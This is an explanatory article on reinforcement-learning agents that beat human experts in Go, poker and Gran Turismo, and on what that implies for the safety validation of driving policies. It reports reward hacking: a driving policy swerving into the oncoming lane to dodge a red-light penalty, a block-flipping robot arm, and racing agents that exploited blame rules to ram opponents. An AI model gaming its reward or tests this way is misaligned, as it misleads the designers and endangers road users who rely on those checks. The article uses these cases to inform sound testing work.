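# Reinforcement-learning agents that exceed their designers' knowledge, and what they mean for the safety validation of driving systems

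## How human knowledge enters a reinforcement-learning driver and its safety tests

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the behaviour that brings the largest total reward. RL agents have beaten the best human players at Go and poker, and researchers now train RL agents to drive simulated cars through city traffic.

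Some of the game-playing agents won with strategies that experts had learned to avoid. The best-known case is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the move broke a convention Go players learn from a very young age. In Go, the result of the game settles whether such a move was good, but driving has no final score that everyone accepts. People write a driving agent's reward and most of its tests, and they decide what counts as a pass.

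### The basic vocabulary, at a crosswalk

A car is 40 metres from a crosswalk and moving at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The state describes the situation at one moment through the car's speed, its distance from the crosswalk, and the pedestrian's position and walking speed. An action is anything the agent can do next, here brake, accelerate, hold its speed or steer. The policy, which training produces, is the rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. After every action, the simulator moves to a new state and the reward function, a formula the designers wrote, produces a number. In this example, it gives −1 for every second that passes, +20 for reaching a point 40 metres beyond the crosswalk, and −100 for touching the pedestrian.

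An agent that looked only at the next second's reward would have no reason to brake until the pedestrian was at the bumper. RL therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, $H$ is the number of steps left, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A low $\gamma$ makes the driving short-sighted: if the car hits the pedestrian on the fifth step, the −100 enters the return as about −66 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, but only about −6 when $\gamma$ is 0.5. The best policy has the highest expected return, which is an average over the different things the pedestrian may do.

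Kiran, Sobh and colleagues (2020) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that no expert explicitly tells the agent how to act. The agent has to try actions of unknown value, and it keeps those that lead to reward. This process can produce strategies that no expert taught, as well as very odd driving.

In self-play, the other road users in the simulation are copies of the learning agent, so the traffic improves as the agent does. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, explain that this worked well in games because, when one side's gain is the other's loss, a reward for winning is enough to produce strong play against any opponent. Driving also requires fitting in with others. A policy trained only with copies of itself can settle on conventions that work among the copies but baffle humans, and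 if it is rewarded only for arriving safely, it may learn to arrive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by placing 32 vehicles at a time in a 200-metre square. One of their models went through 630 years' worth of driving in 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. The cars in that simulation learn to deal with one another, but the pedestrians follow paths fixed in advance and never react to the cars.

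Imitation learning starts from recorded human driving instead. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the data are pairs of a state $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that a human driver took in it, and training minimises the average mismatch between the human's action and the policy's:

$$\text{average mismatch} = \frac{d(a_1, \pi(s_1)) + d(a_2, \pi(s_2)) + \dots + d(a_N, \pi(s_N))}{N}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $N$ is the number of recorded pairs and $d$ measures how far apart the two actions are. The formula contains no reward and no notion of a crash. If the recorded drivers slowed down at crosswalks, the policy slows down at crosswalks. The weakness, according to the survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, is that small errors carry the car into states that the experts never visited, where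 the policy has nothing to copy and the errors compound. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has a good example. Starting close to the edge of the road, a driving model that had learned by imitation drifted off it. The self-play version of the same model slowed down and steered back, having met that kind of trouble often during training.

### Five points of entry

Self-play can start without human driving habits, but experts' knowledge and opinions can still enter at five points: the reward, human demonstrations, the review of the policy's behaviour, the choice of test scenarios, and the acceptance criterion, which is the condition a system must meet to pass a validation test.

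The reward is the most direct of these. The Tartu policies received 0.25 for each waypoint on their route and were penalised for hitting a vehicle or the road border, for crossing the stop line at a red light, and for accelerating, braking or cornering harder than 3 m/s². Those terms measure outcomes that people care about. The same reward function also gives small rewards for keeping near the centre of the lane and pointing along it, which are expert heuristics, or rules of thumb from human practice. Adding such terms to guide learning is called reward shaping. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on RL driving and found shaping in 13. One of the rewards discouraged lane changes, which is usually sensible, but they note that it would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.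 Drawing on the standard textbooks, they recommend that designers "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They also offer eight sanity checks for rewards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searched for a comprehensive framework for validating a driving reward and found nothing beyond those manual checks, some of which it considered impractical for a task as complex as driving.

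Demonstrations contain knowledge that nobody has had to put into words, such as how much room drivers leave pedestrians. They also reflect the drivers' limits. Designers can choose how strongly demonstrations influence an agent. For example, Cornelisse and colleagues train by self-play and add a penalty for departing from a model of human driving. In one version, they fitted that model to just 30 minutes of recordings.

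People also build their own preferences into the reward by watching the policy drive. Eight of the research teams in the survey by Knox and colleagues explained how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had adjusted it by trial and error until they were satisfied with the driving. Human review matters after training too. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations by their policies in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator whose automatic count had treated all 117 alike. They judged that the car had created a dangerous situation in 14% of them, while in 62% there was no other vehicle that it needed to deal with.

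According to *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, test scenarios come from standards and regulations, expert knowledge, real-world data, optimisation and AI-assisted generation. Whatever the source, somebody decides what can vary and within what limits. For example, they might decide that a pedestrian walks at between one and two metres per second and does not turn round halfway.

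The acceptance criterion is often a human driver or a model of one. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, such a system has to match or exceed the safety of a careful, competent human driver, and it may not go on learning and changing itself while it drives. An RL policy would therefore have to be trained before it goes on the road. To apply such a standard in a simulator, engineers need a human reference driver, a model of a competent driver against which they can judge the automated one. A GlobalAutoRegs report on the forum's March session describes the drafts of the rules as relying less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after deployment, and a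 safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.

### Three senses of exceeding human knowledge

People who call an agent "superhuman" may mean that it scores higher than experts on an agreed measure, or that it uses a strategy that experts do not use. An agent may also score higher only because the measure is flawed. Researchers call this "reward hacking" when the flaw is in the reward and the agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

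The crosswalk example shows how easy it is to confuse these. We keep the reward from above, set $\gamma$ to 1 to simplify the sums, and compare an expert driver with three imaginary policies.

| Driver | What happens at the crosswalk | Seconds | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Stops at the line, waits until the pedestrian reaches the far kerb, drives on | 15 | 5 |
| Prompt policy | Stops at the line, drives on as soon as the pedestrian has cleared the lane | 12 | 8 |
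| Rolling policy | Slows down early, never stops, reaches the line just after the pedestrian has cleared the lane | 12 | 8 |
| Squeezing policy | Slows to a crawl, then passes a hand's breadth in front of the pedestrian | 12 | 8 |

The prompt policy does what the expert does, with better timing. The rolling policy does something new, assuming the experts all learned to stop and never tried anything else. The squeezing policy exploits a flaw in the reward, which penalizes contact but not near misses. All three score 8, so the score alone can't be used to distinguish them.

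Recording the gap between car and pedestrian as well would expose the squeezing policy, but only because somebody thought to measure it. Extra checks can also reject acceptable policies. An examiner whose checklist requires a full stop would fail the rolling policy as well as the squeezing one.

Real policies do find such holes. The Tartu simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and the red-light term of the training reward penalises crossing that line. One trained policy avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and going round the end of the line. Sisask and colleagues attributed about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected in CARLA to this manoeuvre.

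Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, place AlphaGo's move 37 on the same spectrum as a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but flipped the red block over instead, because its reward measured the height of that block's underside. They write that there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution, and Dharna and colleagues likewise trace breakthroughs and exploits to the same optimisation process. This view seems too pessimistic for Go, since winning is the whole purpose of the game and move 37 helped to win. It is fair for driving, because nobody has managed to fully specify what driving is meant to achieve.

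### Safety validation and its three tasks

Safety validation means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The system under test is the driving system whose failures the tester is looking for. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), a simulator exposes this system to a sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor noise, and $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the resulting course of events. A safety property $\psi$ is a condition that must hold throughout, for instance that the car never touches the pedestrian. A model $p(\mathbf{x})$ gives the likelihood of each sequence of disturbances in real traffic. The tester needs to see only inputs and outputs, which is convenient when the policy is a large neural network that nobody can read line by line.

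Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

- Falsification looks for any failure at all: an $\mathbf{x}$ such that $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest likelihood: the $\mathbf{x}$ that maximises $p(\mathbf{x})$ subject to $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$.
- Failure probability estimation asks how often failures occur: $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}]$, where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

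Suppose that the pedestrian walks across steadily in 99.5% of cases, breaks into a run in 0.4%, and turns back for a dropped glove in 0.1%, and that the car copes only with the steady walker. Falsification needs to find just one failure, either the runner or the pedestrian who turns back. Most-likely failure analysis has to find the runner. Failure probability estimation has to find the total probability of failure, which is 0.5%, or one crossing in 200. Estimation takes the most work, but *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a method that does it can also produce the other two results. Falsification takes less work, but it tends to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*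 (2024). In adaptive stress testing, an RL agent searches for the most likely failure, so RL can be used both to drive the car and to test it.

According to Corso and colleagues, a system passes when an adequate search has found no failure or when the probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. People have to decide what is adequate and what is acceptable. *Black Box Safety Validation*, the Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the same methods, leaves open how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when the search finds no failure.

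Experts also choose $\psi$ and often build $p$. If they chose "never touches the pedestrian" for $\psi$, a policy that always squeezed past with a hand's breadth to spare would show no failures in any of the three tasks, because the test, like the reward, would not require a safe distance. If they left the dropped glove out of the possible disturbances, no search algorithm, however good, could find it.

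When the agent has found something the expert does not know, which of the reward, the demonstrations, the review, the scenarios and the acceptance criterion still work? One that works lets the rolling policy through and stops the squeezing one.

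## Board games and poker: strategies the experts had rejected or never tried

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. The board allows about $10^{170}$ positions, far too many for any computer to examine. Human players rely on rules of thumb that they have refined over thousands of years.

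### How self-play gets past its teachers

The first AlphaGo, built by Google's AI lab DeepMind, initially learned from human experts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that one of AlphaGo's neural networks learned to predict the experts' moves and then improved through RL, while a second learned to predict the winner from any position.

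AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. Its single network starts with random weights. For a position $s$, the network returns a probability for each move and a value $v$, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).

Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. A simulation plays forward from the current position, and at every step it takes the move $a$ with the highest score:

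$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times simulations have tried it, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term grows while simulations try other moves, so the search can try even a move with a very low probability. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path.

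Suppose the network assigns a familiar move a probability of 60% and a strange one 1%, and ignore all other moves. With $c = 1$ and the familiar move's average value steady at 0.1, the search first tries the strange move after about 200 simulations. If the positions behind it then turn out to be worth 0.3, the strange move gets all of the remaining 1,400 or so simulations, or 87% of the total.

At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, which gives $z = +1$ or $-1$ for each player. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity small (a further term, left out here, keeps the weights from growing too large):

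$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here $\pi_a$ is the share of simulations that went to move $a$, and $p_a$ is the network's probability for that move. The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the real result, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards the search's choices, which are usually better. A better network makes the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeats.

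Imitation learning can use almost the same formula. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network by setting $\pi_a$ to 1 for whatever move a human expert had played. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it was the weaker player because its training rewarded only copying experts. The self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

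After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. That score exaggerates the benefit of dropping the human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and used some handcrafted features. A second AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. This suggests that the human games and handcrafted features had become a handicap, though a smaller one than the 100–0 result implies.

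AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the exact rules, a scoring method, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) relay the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection that the program is a hybrid of learning and built-in human knowledge, because it did not learn tree search for itself. Marcus has a point, but the designers did not tell it which moves are good. They even let it fill in its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive, which all previous programs had ruled out.

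### Moves that experts had learned to avoid

Much of the first-hand testimony about such moves comes from Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. In 16 of them, scientists give previously undocumented accounts of their own work. The rest come from public interviews and publications, and the collectors sometimes asked the authors for more details. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model would manipulate or coerce people. Because they chose the cases for being surprising, the collection cannot be used to estimate how often RL agents find something new. Many of the witnesses also helped build the systems they describe.

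AlphaGo's move 37, played in Seoul in 2016, was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side facing the centre. David Silver, who was there with the AlphaGo team, recalls that Go players are taught to play it only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought the human operator had misplaced the stone. Lucas Baker was explaining the games to colleagues in DeepMind's London office. Marc Lanctot, who was there, remembers that Baker paused, taken aback, and that the group spent the next hour or two trying to work out the plan behind the move. According to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, the stone turned out about a hundred moves later to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

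AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing that move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. It had learned human habits correctly from human games, but self-play and search outweighed that knowledge in its choice of move.

AlphaGo Zero provides cleaner evidence because it was trained without human games. During training it discovered many of the joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was common in professional play, but it later found a variation that nobody had known and played that more often. Silver says that top players now study AlphaGo Zero's joseki. I would not expect a program with just an eccentric style to find the professionals' sequences first and replace them only as it got stronger. Google DeepMind (2018) reported a similar pattern in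 chess, where AlphaZero found common human openings and ideas about king safety before adding its own. Researchers have since tried to extract those new concepts for human use.

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a backgammon program called TD-Gammon by self-play. For some opening rolls, it preferred to split its two rearmost checkers, while experts favoured a riskier move called slotting. Canaan and colleagues write that computer rollouts, which play a position out many times, have since confirmed that splitting is better, and it is now the standard choice for those rolls. The rollouts are stronger evidence than a famous win because they tested the disputed move itself.

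Poker experts had a good reason for avoiding the winning strategy. Libratus played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with hidden cards in which players can bet up to all their chips. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, reports that Libratus defeated four top professionals over 120,000 hands. It won by 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets), or more than $1.8 million in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked. Sandholm said the techniques used no human data or expert knowledge of poker.

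Brown and Sandholm describe Libratus as using a game-theoretic method, although Dharna and colleagues call it a neural-network-based agent. The program computed a blueprint for its overall strategy in advance, then worked out the details in real time as each hand developed. The underlying algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation, is closely related to RL. It plays against itself, tracks how much better each alternative would have done at every decision (the "regret"), and shifts towards the alternatives with the highest regret.

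The size of Libratus's bets surprised the professionals. Noam Brown recalls that a human with 100 dollars in the pot might bet between 25 and 100, or 150 when feeling adventurous, whereas Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. Top players associated such "overbets" with bad players who push all their chips in for no reason. Brown says overbets work if the bettor has the right balance of strong hands and bluffs. An opponent whose hand beats every bluff but loses to every strong hand must pay 100 dollars to call a 100-dollar bet into a pot of 100, and stands to win 200, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. If the bet is 10,000, the opponent pays 10,000 to win 10,100, and the break-even point rises to almost one in two. A bigger bet therefore lets a careful player bluff more often, but a player who gets the mix wrong loses heavily, and experts had mostly seen careless players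 overbet. Every evening the organisers gave the professionals a log of all the hands Libratus had held, and they still lost. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

Experts can also have a reason to keep avoiding a strategy after an agent has shown that it works. In the board game Diplomacy, players command European powers before the First World War. Meta's agent Diplodocus learned a version in which they may not talk to one another. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop a related agent, says that Diplodocus played Germany as a naval power and left its western border open to France. Most opponents playing France never attacked. Zijlstra suspects that copying this opening would improve his average result, but he won't do it because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Dharna and colleagues think this difference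 is general: RL maximises the expected reward, while human rules of thumb give extra weight to the worst outcome and leave a margin for it. Using up that margin in a board game means losing a few games, but a rule for how a car passes a pedestrian may exist only to preserve the margin.

### What human players learned from the programs

Professional Go players made better moves after superhuman programs arrived, which suggests that the programs' new strategies are useful to people as well as computers. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, found this by using a superhuman program to compare more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 with its own choices. They also found that, after such programs arrived, players more often made moves that nobody had played before, and a larger share of these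 moves were good.

*Computers and chess masters*, a review of this research, describes a study in which players' decision quality was fairly stable until a free engine of this type came out in early 2017. Decision quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by about two points in under two years, with the largest gains among younger players. This timing is consistent with players learning from the engine. The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the software, did not improve significantly, unlike their peers who had it.

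Judging human moves with an AI is somewhat circular, since a player who copies the AI will score well whether or not the copied moves are good. AlphaGo also seems to have sped up a change that had already begun. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Players' tolerance for this interdependence began to rise after 2008, when tree-search programs much weaker than AlphaGo were appearing, and peaked in 2016–2019. Human error rates still climb as unresolved fights accumulate, so professionals have not fully mastered the more complicated positions they now enter.

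### The trap that a beginner would avoid

AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Lee's move 78 in that game helped him win and had the same odds as move 37, 1 in 10,000. A single loss reveals little about how often such weaknesses occur or how bad they are, so other researchers later searched for them systematically.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary, an RL agent, solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. Its training closely resembled AlphaGo Zero's, with two changes. The adversary trained only on its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it, and its tree search predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's network, which the researchers could query but not look inside. They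 started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained on. A ban on early passing stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program. This one lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

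This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, a search that takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs.

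People can copy the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each: a later KataGo with much more of this training, a version that had gone through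 nine rounds of attack and repair, and a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

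All four adversaries in the table used some variant of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack on the December 2023 network, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The defences made attacks take more computing power, and one new adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But the repairs they tested taught the program about particular rings, while a human who understands one ring can deal with others.

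A program that is superhuman on average can still fail badly in rare positions. Its win rate is an average over the opponents it has met, and ordinary opponents do not build these rings. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. A driving policy could have a comparable weakness that millions of uneventful kilometres in ordinary traffic would not reveal. The comparison has limits, because other road users rarely want to cause a crash and can't practise thousands of times against a frozen copy of the car, but a rare situation can also arise without anyone intending it.

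KataGo plays far better than any professional, but it misjudges a shape that amateurs easily learn to handle. An expert's rule of thumb can therefore catch some of an agent's worst mistakes even if it is worse than the agent's policy on average.

### What games provide that roads do not

AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, so a move in its search had the same effect as in a real match, whereas a driving simulator can only approximate how a pedestrian will react. Go also supplies a correct score, although people still had to choose which scoring rules to use. Human scoring rules are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so Silver and colleagues trained with a computer-friendly version and used Chinese rules for the matches. The early-passing trick against KataGo relied on this kind of computer-friendly scoring.

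AI has also contradicted expert expectations in mathematics, which has exact rules, as these games do. Mathematicians had shown that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices, is at most about 2.37, and many expected it to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI has since released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that it is exactly 9/4.

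Finally, mistakes in Go do almost no harm. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and could lose as many games as it needed to, at about 0.4 seconds of search per move. A driving policy can make its early mistakes in a simulator, but what it learns from them depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is and how well the score measures good driving. Motor racing lies in between. The agent Gran Turismo Sophy could practise safely in a video game and had a clear finishing order to aim at, but it also had to respect rules of fair driving that are hard to write down.

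## Racing: beating champions under rules that are hard to write down

Gran Turismo Sophy, or GT Sophy, is an RL agent that Sony AI built to race in *Gran Turismo Sport*, a PlayStation game known for its realistic physics. In 2021 it beat some of the game's best players, first in time trials and then in a team race, which it won on its second attempt. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its training.

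### How GT Sophy learned to drive

Ten times a second, the agent sets the steering and either the throttle or the brake. Its inputs include a map of roughly the next six seconds of track, the load on each tyre, and the position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars. It learned without recordings of human driving.

The learning algorithm trains an actor, which is the policy, alongside a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow each action. A standard critic estimates only the average return. GT Sophy's critic estimates 32 points spread across the range of possible returns, so it can represent a manoeuvre that usually works but sometimes ends in a spin. Training pulls these estimates towards targets of the form

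$$y_j = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^6 r_{t+7} + \gamma^7 Z_j$$

The first seven terms are rewards the agent received, and $Z_j$ is one of the critic's estimates of what follows them. A further term, omitted here, encourages varied actions. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9896, so a reward 6.6 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. This horizon is long enough for the agent to slow down before a corner and regain speed on the way out. On the Lago Maggiore track, a version with a standard critic was not faster than the best human.

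The reward is a weighted sum of up to eight terms, with weights the designers tuned by hand. The main term is progress, the number of metres the car has advanced along the centre line since the last step. The centre line is used only to measure distance, and the car does not have to follow it. Cutting a corner would also count as progress, so the designers withheld this reward while the car was off the course and added a penalty that grew with its speed and the time it spent there. They also penalised hitting walls and, on two of the three tracks, sliding the tyres.

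Progress alone did not teach the agent to race. Behind a fast opponent, it learned to follow and collect its reward without risking a crash. The designers therefore added a passing term:

$$R_{\text{pass}} = \sum_i (d_i - d_i')$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to opponent $i$ before the step and $d_i'$ is the distance after it. Both are negative when the opponent is behind. The sum includes only cars up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. Moving from 5 metres behind a car to 5 metres in front adds 10 to the reward, and losing the place again subtracts 10, so the agent can't gain reward by repeatedly swapping places.

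None of these terms specifies a racing line or a braking point. The tyre-slip penalty is the closest to an expert heuristic, because the designers included it to help the agent learn to keep control.

### Lines that drivers copied, and lines they would not risk

Within a day or two of training, GT Sophy was faster than 95% of the players in a reference dataset. It then trained for at least nine more days, accumulating more than 45,000 hours of driving, to gain the last few tenths of a second. On 2 July 2021, three leading drivers tried to beat its lap times. They could watch a "ghost" of its car on the track as they drove.

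| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap (s) | GT Sophy's lap (s) | Gap (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 | 1.547 |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 | 0.217 |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 | 1.808 |

GT Sophy responds in about 23 to 30 milliseconds, while a common figure for professional athletes is 200 to 250. Its faster reactions do not explain the result, because it still set superhuman times at Maggiore when Wurman and colleagues retrained it with added delays of up to 250 milliseconds. It had more exact information about the track and its tyres than a human gets, although the humans could change gear and steer more smoothly.

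Fraga said that drivers usually sacrifice some speed entering a corner to get a better exit. GT Sophy carried more speed in and came out just as fast or faster, a line that Fraga said "was not a possibility before because we never realized it". Jones had been braking later than GT Sophy into the first turn but losing the advantage at the exit, and decided to copy the agent. Gallo, who had also seen the ghost, later improved to 114.181 seconds at Maggiore, faster than GT Sophy's lap at the event.

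In Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022), Jones says of some of GT Sophy's lines that "I could probably do them once", but that she would never attempt them in a race. That is sensible for a human, because a line with no room for error is fast only if the driver can repeat it. GT Sophy's average lap at Maggiore was about as quick as the best lap any human had recorded there, so the experts' more cautious line can be right for them but needlessly slow for the agent.

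### The team race it lost

On the same day, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the best Japanese drivers on all three tracks. Each finisher scored between 1 and 10 points, with double points at Sarthe. The humans won 86–70.

Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the defeat to three faults:

- **A spin.** Each car had one policy for driving alone and another for traffic. One car switched between them halfway through a corner, at a speed the traffic policy couldn't handle.
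- **Slow driving behind distant cars.** GT Sophy lost speed when an opponent was 40 to 80 metres ahead. It had met few such situations in training, and it relied too much on an input that indicated only whether any car was within 75 metres.
- **Giving way.** One car passed Tomoaki Yamanaka on the last lap at Sarthe, then braked and let Yamanaka back through. Its training opponents had never been able to catch up after it overtook them.

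The designers replaced the two policies with one deeper network and removed the misleading input. They also added training situations with cars at the neglected distances, trained stronger opponents, and wrote new tests for hesitant driving. In the rematch on 21 October, GT Sophy took the top two places in every race and won 104–52.

A retired competitive driver helped choose the race situations used in training, but the first team race still exposed gaps. The designers could not test for Yamanaka's move until they had seen it.

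### Turning a steward's judgement into a penalty

In racing, human stewards review incidents and decide who deserves a penalty. They tolerate some light contact and consider how a collision affected the other car. GT Sophy received data from the game on whether contact had happened, but not on who was at fault. Alisa Devlic, one of the researchers, recalls in Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) that the team had neither precise rules nor a dataset for the agent to learn from.

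Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes what happened as the designers changed the contact penalties.

| Contact penalty | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| A penalty for any collision, in the first tests | Sometimes braked near opponents or gave way to them |
| A very large penalty for any collision | Pulled over, waited for the others to pass, then drove alone |
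| A penalty only when handwritten rules blamed the agent | Found loopholes and hit opponents without being penalised |
| A small penalty for any collision, plus larger ones for flagrant collisions | Raced closely, with a few penalties from the stewards |

The early agents were timid because the reward also punished them for collisions that other drivers had caused. The designers then tried penalising only collisions that were the agent's fault. They had too few labelled examples to train a classifier to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. Just over a week before the July event, agents trained with such rules rammed opponents out of the way and blocked aggressively. The test drivers warned that stewards would disqualify the agents from a real race.

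In the final reward, the designers penalised collisions without trying to decide who was to blame in every case. A small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes. A second penalty applied when the agent ran into the car in front. It grew with the square of the difference in speed, so a difference of 10 metres per second drew 25 times the penalty of a difference of 2. At Sarthe, where raising the general penalty had made the agent very timid, the designers added a third. It applied to rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, and to any collision in a curve unless an opponent had hit the agent from behind.

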